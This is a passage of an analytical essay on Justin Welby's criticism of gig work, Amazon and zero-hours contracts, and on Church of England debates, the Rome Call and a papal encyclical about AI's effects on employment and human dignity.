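Jenkins also objected to the use of God in partisan arguments, and Welby was vulnerable to this criticism. Welby had warned that it was dangerous for left or right to claim God for itself, but when he complained that a third of lenders and debt collectors did not contribute to debt charities, he added "And God replies" and quoted Amos. A Christian could believe every word of Amos and still think that someone other than lenders should fund debt advice. On Universal Credit, Welby admitted that he was no "technical expert", and by William Temple's rule he should probably have said only that benefits must be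 enough to live on.

### Amazon and the Church's own record

Welby's sharpest attack was on Amazon. He said it paid almost no tax, and that taxpayers had to support its workers through benefits because it did not pay a real living wage. Amazon replied, in the Church Times' *Church Commissioners defend multi-million-pound stake in Amazon* (2018), that it paid all the taxes required and gave permanent warehouse staff shares worth £1,000 or more a year. This did not answer his point about tax, since he had blamed the tax system and had not accused Amazon of breaking the law. His point about benefits is more doubtful. Workers who lose low-paid jobs usually need more support from the state, so their employer may be saving taxpayers money. Three weeks after the speech, Amazon announced a minimum wage of £9.50 an hour in Britain and £10.50 in the London area, above the real living wage of the time.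 It announced a rise in the United States on the same day, after political pressure there, so Welby can claim little credit.

Amazon was also one of the Church's 20 largest global shareholdings. The BBC's *Church of England to keep Amazon shares despite Welby criticism* reported that the Church Commissioners, who manage the Church's investments, would keep the shares because they said being "in the room" with such companies was most effective. They had not attended an Amazon annual meeting since 2016, according to Premier Christian News, though they said they voted all their shares and met company representatives. Daniel Beunza defended this kind of engagement in Cass Business School's *Archbishop’s critics overlook the rise of shareholder engagement*. Selling the shares would not have changed Amazon's tax bill, but a small shareholder's vote probably wouldn't either, and the Commissioners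 named no change they had obtained.

The zero-hours contracts were more embarrassing. The Archbishops' Council, of which Welby was joint president, had advised parishes to use them. In PoliticsHome's *Archbishop of Canterbury accused of hypocrisy*, the Conservative MP Ben Bradley told him to "practise what he preaches". The Church said that the advice dated from 2013 and did not reflect its current thinking. The BBC's *Gloucester Cathedral offers Welby's 'evil' contracts* quotes the cathedral as saying that it used the contracts for occasional tasks such as events and was committed to paying the living wage.

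Hypocrisy does not make an argument false, and Welby did not run the cathedrals, which govern themselves. But the cathedrals defended their contracts as reasonable instead of apologising for an evil, so either Welby's claim was too broad or they should have stopped using the contracts.

### The law since 2018

In February 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Uber's drivers were "workers", a legal status between employee and self-employed, with rights to the minimum wage and paid holiday. The judges pointed to Uber's control over fares and contract terms, and to its penalties for drivers who turned down too many trips. They also held that drivers were working whenever they were logged in within their licensed area and willing to accept trips. But Uber then agreed to guarantee the minimum wage only from when a driver accepted a trip. Welby's comparison with the dockers fits best here,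 because they had also resented waiting without pay.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 goes further on zero-hours contracts, though it does not ban them. According to Bowery's *ERA reforms in depth*, eligible workers will have the right to an offer of a contract that reflects the hours they regularly work, to reasonable notice of shifts, and to payment when an employer cancels or shortens a shift at short notice. People who prefer to stay on zero-hours contracts may do so, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Zero hours contracts reforms*. This choice largely meets the Dean of Norwich's objection. The three rights resemble the commission's 2018 proposals, but without the 20 per cent premium. None was in force when the government's consultation on the details closed on 25 August 2026, and the government plans to introduce them in 2027.

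The minimum wage reached £12.71 in April 2026 and now applies in full from the age of 21, as the commission wanted, but it remained below the real living wage of £13.45.

Welby's call for unions in the gig economy has had mixed results. Uber recognised the GMB union in 2021, but in 2023 the Supreme Court held that riders for the delivery company Deliveroo had no right to compel it to bargain with their union, largely because they could send substitutes to do their work. The GMB lost a recognition vote at Amazon's Coventry warehouse by 28 votes in 2024 and blamed pressure from managers, which Amazon denied. The commission had proposed versions of two measures in the 2025 Act, which gives unions a right to seek access to workplaces, including digitally, and requires employers to tell staff that they may join a union.

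## From automation to artificial intelligence: the Synod and the Rome Call

Newspapers first described Welby as a critic of robots in January 2015, more than three years before he told the TUC that embracing automation risked human dignity. He spoke about technology several more times up to 2024, usually in a few paragraphs of a speech on another subject.

### The robots of 2015

On 23 January 2015 Welby gave the opening talk at a conference session on Wall Street, Trinity Church's *Is Inequality Sinful?* (2015). The Daily Telegraph covered it in Bingham's *Archbishop of Canterbury's dystopian vision of robot future* (2015). Welby said that artificial intelligence and gene therapies would grow, and that economists such as Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, expected a small minority to gain most from them while most people's incomes stagnated. The report gave the impression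 that robots were his theme, but the words it quotes from him do not mention robots. They came from an article by Summers, which the newspaper summarised alongside the speech.

A reader commenting on the report objected that the headline picked out a minor part of the speech, which is fair. The reader also argued that the rich pay for new medical treatments first and everyone else gets them later at a lower price. This is a good reply on gene therapy but a weaker one on wages, because cheaper medicine does not replace the pay of someone who has lost their job.

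Most of the talk was about the Bible. Welby called equality "a gift in creation", and the Church Times' *Welby deplores wealth inequality* (2015) reports that he also saw in scripture God's blessing on people who create wealth for the common good. His argument about generosity is the most useful for thinking about AI. According to the Anglican Journal, he said that gross inequality leads to abuse "even if every wealthy person is generous", because the poor then depend on paternalism when they should be able to rely on justice. On this view, the owners of a fully automated economy could still do wrong even if they paid everyone else a comfortable allowance, if nobody could hold them to it.

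### How the lion became tame

In February 2020 Welby spoke on a passage from the First Letter of Peter, which warns church leaders that the devil prowls like a roaring lion. According to the transcript published by Anglican Ink (2020), he placed artificial intelligence and biotechnology among shadowy animals that the Church was only beginning to make out. He said they might be "aids to the shepherd" or the lion "which transforms our world into greater injustice and inequality". His examples concerned attempts to redesign human beings, including attempts to eliminate disability, and he did not mention jobs.

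He had become more hopeful by July 2022, when he addressed the Lambeth Conference, a meeting of Anglican bishops from around the world. His keynote, *Archbishop of Canterbury* (2022), compares new knowledge to a lion that can be "domesticated and made to serve", whereas climate change can only be killed. It describes two paths. On one, countries share the knowledge, so that farmers hit by global warming can still grow food and people in drought have clean water. On the other, the rich take the gains, and "the poor are shut out of the gains and live as they can". He thought rich countries had already taken the second path with Covid vaccines.

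Welby proposed an Anglican network on science and technology, through which church schools and universities would spread knowledge and contribute to ethical debate. The network might make Anglicans better informed, but it would not give poor countries a right to use anyone's patents or computers, so they would still depend on the generosity that he had found inadequate in 2015. He also joked that his grandchildren would be horrified to learn that people once drove their own cars, but he did not mention people who drive for a living.

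By 2024 Welby was calling science and technology "a lion that can and must be tamed for the common good". In October that year, in UK Parliament's *Archbishop of Canterbury* (2024), he described the common good as a question of how to spread the benefits of a very wealthy society justly. He had asked much the same question on Wall Street, but he never settled on a mechanism for sharing the gains. The people he feared for changed from most earners in 2015 to British gig workers in 2018 and the world's poorer countries in 2022.

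### The Synod debates work

On 24 February 2024 Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, introduced a motion on the future of work to the General Synod. His office said in a paper that new technology threatened to eliminate more jobs than it replaced, with no process for sharing the costs and benefits fairly, according to the Church Times' *Bishop warns about the working realities of an AI future* (2024). In his speech, reported by the Church of England (2024), Croft also described the "ghost work" behind AI, such as labelling data for low pay in developing countries, and the surveillance built into ordinary office software.

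The motion called for advice on fair work "in the context of the fourth industrial revolution now in progress". "Fourth industrial revolution" is a label for economic change driven by AI, robotics and biotechnology. The phrase was in Oxford's original text, but Welby did not use it in his reported remarks to the Synod, his later statement in Rome or his comments on technology in 2020 and 2022.

Nick Baines, the Bishop of Leeds, thought the Synod should be more positive about AI. "We create jobs when we go through change," he said. He was right about the past two centuries as a whole, but the new jobs often went to different people in different places, as the dockers found. His point answers a forecast of permanent mass unemployment, but not Croft's complaint that nobody had agreed how to share the costs.

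The motion also endorsed the five principles of Fairwork, a research project that rates gig-economy platforms. The Church of England's *The Future of Work* (2024), a background note for members, lists them as fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. For a courier, they would mean earning at least the minimum wage after costs, protection from the risks of the road, terms she can understand, a way to appeal if the app blocks her account, and the freedom to organise. The last is close to what Welby had asked for at the TUC.

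Welby himself contributed an amendment endorsing the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles that the Pontifical Academy for Life had launched in 2020 with technology companies and the Italian government. Tim Bull, a canon from St Albans, supported the Call's aim of transparency but doubted its approach. Under the Call, as he described it, AI systems "must be understandable so that all can know how they work". This standard is very demanding, because even the engineers who build large AI models cannot fully explain the models' outputs. A courier whose account has been blocked needs only the reason for the decision and someone with the power to reverse it, which Fairwork's principle on management requires.

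Marcus Walker, a London priest, gave the harshest speech, accusing the Church of "gross hypocrisy". He said that any priest on a stipend who worked more than 50 hours a week earned less than the minimum wage, and that the Church treated unpaid clergy as free labour. At the minimum wage, then £10.42, working 50 hours a week for a year paid about £27,100, close to a typical stipend, though most parish clergy also get a free house. The Synod responded in part by adding a clause on the living wage, but the clause covers "employees" and so excludes most clergy, who are legally office-holders.

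Members carried five of the ten amendments, according to the Diocese of Canterbury's *Reports from General Synod*, and approved the final motion on 26 February by a show of hands. In it, the Synod:

- declared that purposeful work, "whether paid or unpaid", has dignity and value and is an important part of a flourishing life;
- endorsed the Rome Call;
- endorsed and commended the Fairwork principles;
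- encouraged parishes, cathedrals and other Church bodies to pay employees at least the living wage and to have regard for work-life balance and dignity at work;
- asked the Faith and Order Commission and the Mission and Public Affairs Committee for advice on fair work, including women's work, biblical teaching, pay ratios and a basic income.

Robert Innes, who chaired the Faith and Order Commission, had warned that the commission was not "a standing army of theologians" and that the Church had cut back its central theological staff. Despite this warning, Synod members gave the commission the work, which their amendments had already expanded.

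### What Welby signed

Welby signed the Rome Call on behalf of the Church of England on 30 April 2024, during a meeting in Rome of the primates, the leaders of the Anglican Communion's member churches. The Diocese of Oxford's *Church of England joins Rome's Call for AI Ethics following Synod pledge* (2024) presents the signing as the final stage of the Synod's commitment.

Vatican News' *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome Call for AI ethics* lists the Call's six principles as transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Suppose an insurer replaces 300 claims handlers with software that explains its decisions, treats customers alike, rarely fails and keeps their data safe, and a named director answers for it. The insurer has satisfied five of the six principles. The sixth, inclusion, might protect the 300 workers, because the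 Call explains it as considering everyone's needs so that everyone can benefit, but the Call does not specify what the insurer would owe them.

When it announced the signature, Rome Call (2024) described the document as one that "resists the gradual replacement of people in the workplace". The Call itself is weaker. Its signatories want innovation to support human beings and nature, and not gradually replace them with technologies that act like rational beings but are not human. That sentence does not mention the workplace, and it covers nature as well as people, so it is hard to read as a rule about employment. The companies that signed do not seem to have read it that way. IBM, which signed in 2020, said in 2023 that AI could replace about 7,800 of its back-office jobs within five years.

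Welby's statement on signing did not mention jobs either. He said AI offered "enormous potential" and that its advances "cannot be the sole property of its developers" but must benefit people everywhere, the climate and sustainable development. He ended by asking everyone to centre their work on the dignity of every human being, "created by God, not for profit or productivity".

### Why losing work would matter

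If God did not create people for productivity, it is hard to see why a machine that produces more than they do should threaten their dignity. The machine cannot reduce their God-given worth, so it must threaten their standing or what they are able to do. The Synod's decision to add the words "paid or unpaid" helps in judging the possible answers.

If a translator who earned £32,000 a year loses her clients to software, the simplest reason to worry about her is that she has lost her income and may no longer be able to live decently. This harm is serious, but the government could repair it by paying her £32,000 a year for life. Income also cannot explain why the Synod found dignity in unpaid work.

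Croft answered by appealing to purpose, telling the Synod that if work became entirely optional, as Elon Musk had suggested, "the challenge would be to find meaning in life". The amendment weakens this as an argument for protecting jobs, because the translator might find as much purpose in teaching refugees English unpaid, if she could afford to. Some people, such as a man with advanced dementia, cannot do any work, paid or unpaid. Abigail Ogier, who proposed the amendment, said that people's value as children of God did not depend on their circumstances. That is true of the man with dementia too, so purpose may be part of a good life, but it cannot be the basis of anyone's worth.

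A third possibility is that the translator has lost power. While clients needed her, she could refuse a bad rate or take her skill to a competitor. If she lives on an allowance, she depends on whoever pays it, which is the paternalism Welby condemned on Wall Street. She still has a vote, and a legal right to the allowance would be better than a gift, but she can no longer withhold anything other people need. Unpaid workers already have this problem. The value of women's unpaid ministry was affirmed, but Deborah McIsaac told the Synod that these women called themselves "the invisible group" and that nobody consulted them.

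Finally, work lets people take part in a community that relies on them. Unpaid work can do this as well as a job, and caring for a neighbour may do it better than translating contracts alone at home. But this participation depends on other people's recognition. An earlier amendment from Sandra Turner would have named child rearing and caring for the frail and old. Paul Butler, the Bishop of Durham, supported it because "naming them does matter", but it lost by 124 votes to 88. If machines also take over some of the caring and teaching, the translator will have fewer chances to do unpaid work that others rely on.

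In his own statements, Welby emphasized income and power more than purpose, repeatedly asking who would receive the gains and who would control them. Purpose was mainly Croft's concern. The difference matters for policy because someone who cares only about income could accept mass automation with generous benefits, while someone who cares about power would also want unions, or for workers to own a share of the machines.

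### Later Church statements

Welby announced his resignation in November 2024, after an independent review criticised his handling of abuse allegations. In his first interview afterwards, he spoke to the BBC about that failure. He has since discussed human dignity and solidarity in a podcast with Wright, *Faith in the Public Square with Bishop Justin Welby*, but the published summary does not mention AI. He appears to have said little or nothing about AI since leaving office.

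Others in the Church continued the work in October 2025, when academics and policy advisers responded to the Synod's concerns in a series of articles in the journal *Crucible*, according to Anglican Ink's *Renewed call for national conversation on AI and the Future of Work* (2025). Christian Today's *Church leaders urge national debate on AI's impact on work and dignity* quotes several of the contributors. Becky Plummer, a parliamentary researcher for two bishops, wrote that work "is neither who we are" nor irrelevant to our identity, which is about as much as the purpose argument can support. Simon Cross argued that people shape how technology develops, including in the gig economy, and Kathryn Pritchard warned that AI systems built on data that leaves out women's work may continue to leave it out.

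Welby's successor, Sarah Mullally, opened a House of Lords debate on AI on 5 June 2026. She said that everyone has an inherent dignity "regardless of who we are or what we do" (Archbishop of Canterbury, 2026). She called work one of the most profound areas of purpose and asked how politicians would help young people as AI agents spread. She also said that the human ability to think and create surpasses that of AI. Her argument would be safer without this claim, which may stop being true because AI is improving quickly. If dignity does not depend on what people do, it does not depend on whether they do it better than a machine.

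Mullally cited *Magnifica Humanitas*, a new encyclical on AI by Pope Leo XIV, who had taken office in May 2025. The encyclical goes much further on employment than the Rome Call (Leo XIV, 2026). Leo welcomes machines that take over dangerous or repetitive tasks, but says that protecting employment must remain "the general rule" and that higher profits cannot justify systematically sacrificing jobs. He says that whenever employers introduce AI, they should take verifiable measures to protect workers' employment, retraining and participation. The insurer in the earlier example would therefore have to show what it had done for its 300 claims handlers.

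Leo XIV rejects financial assistance as the only response because he wants people to live with dignity through their own work. He also worries that a society which employs only a few people would leave the rest without responsibility or daily tasks, however well it supported them. Purpose and participation therefore matter more in his account than in Welby's. But if his rule means that an employer must protect every job before automating, customers may wait longer for a cheaper or better service, and some of them will be poorer than the workers. Leo accepts that no single solution suits every place, but he does not say how to weigh customers' interests against workers'.

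### Are people being left behind?

In a lecture on work and technology, Susskind (2025) reported that 30 per cent of British workers thought robots and computers could replace them within twenty years. He pointed out that people have repeatedly had such fears since the Industrial Revolution, so the fear alone is weak evidence of what will happen.

Evidence from employers is more worrying. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, compared British firms before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In a 2025 paper, he found that the firms most exposed to AI had cut employment by about 4.5 per cent relative to others, and junior posts by about 5.8 per cent. In January 2026 the bank Morgan Stanley reported that British companies using AI said it had reduced their staff by a net 8 per cent in a year, a worse result than in the United States, Germany, Japan or Australia.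 That figure is self-reported, and managers may prefer to attribute to AI cuts that had more to do with weak sales or the 2025 rise in employers' National Insurance.

Mullally told the Lords that record numbers of people aged 18 to 24 were not in work, education or training, and that AI agents would make this worse. The total does not show how much AI has contributed so far, since more than a million people aged 16 to 24 were in the same position in 2011, after the financial crisis and long before employers used chatbots. But the fall in junior posts at firms exposed to AI suggests she was right to worry most about the young.

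None of this yet confirms the forecast Welby repeated in 2015 that incomes would stagnate for the great majority. He was talking about the next forty years, but these studies measure jobs over only a few years and don't show what happened to the incomes of the people who lost them. If the losses continue to fall on junior posts, many of the people affected will never have been hired. As on the docks, a union can do little for them, and an employer could carry out all of Leo XIV's measures for its existing workers without helping those who were never hired.
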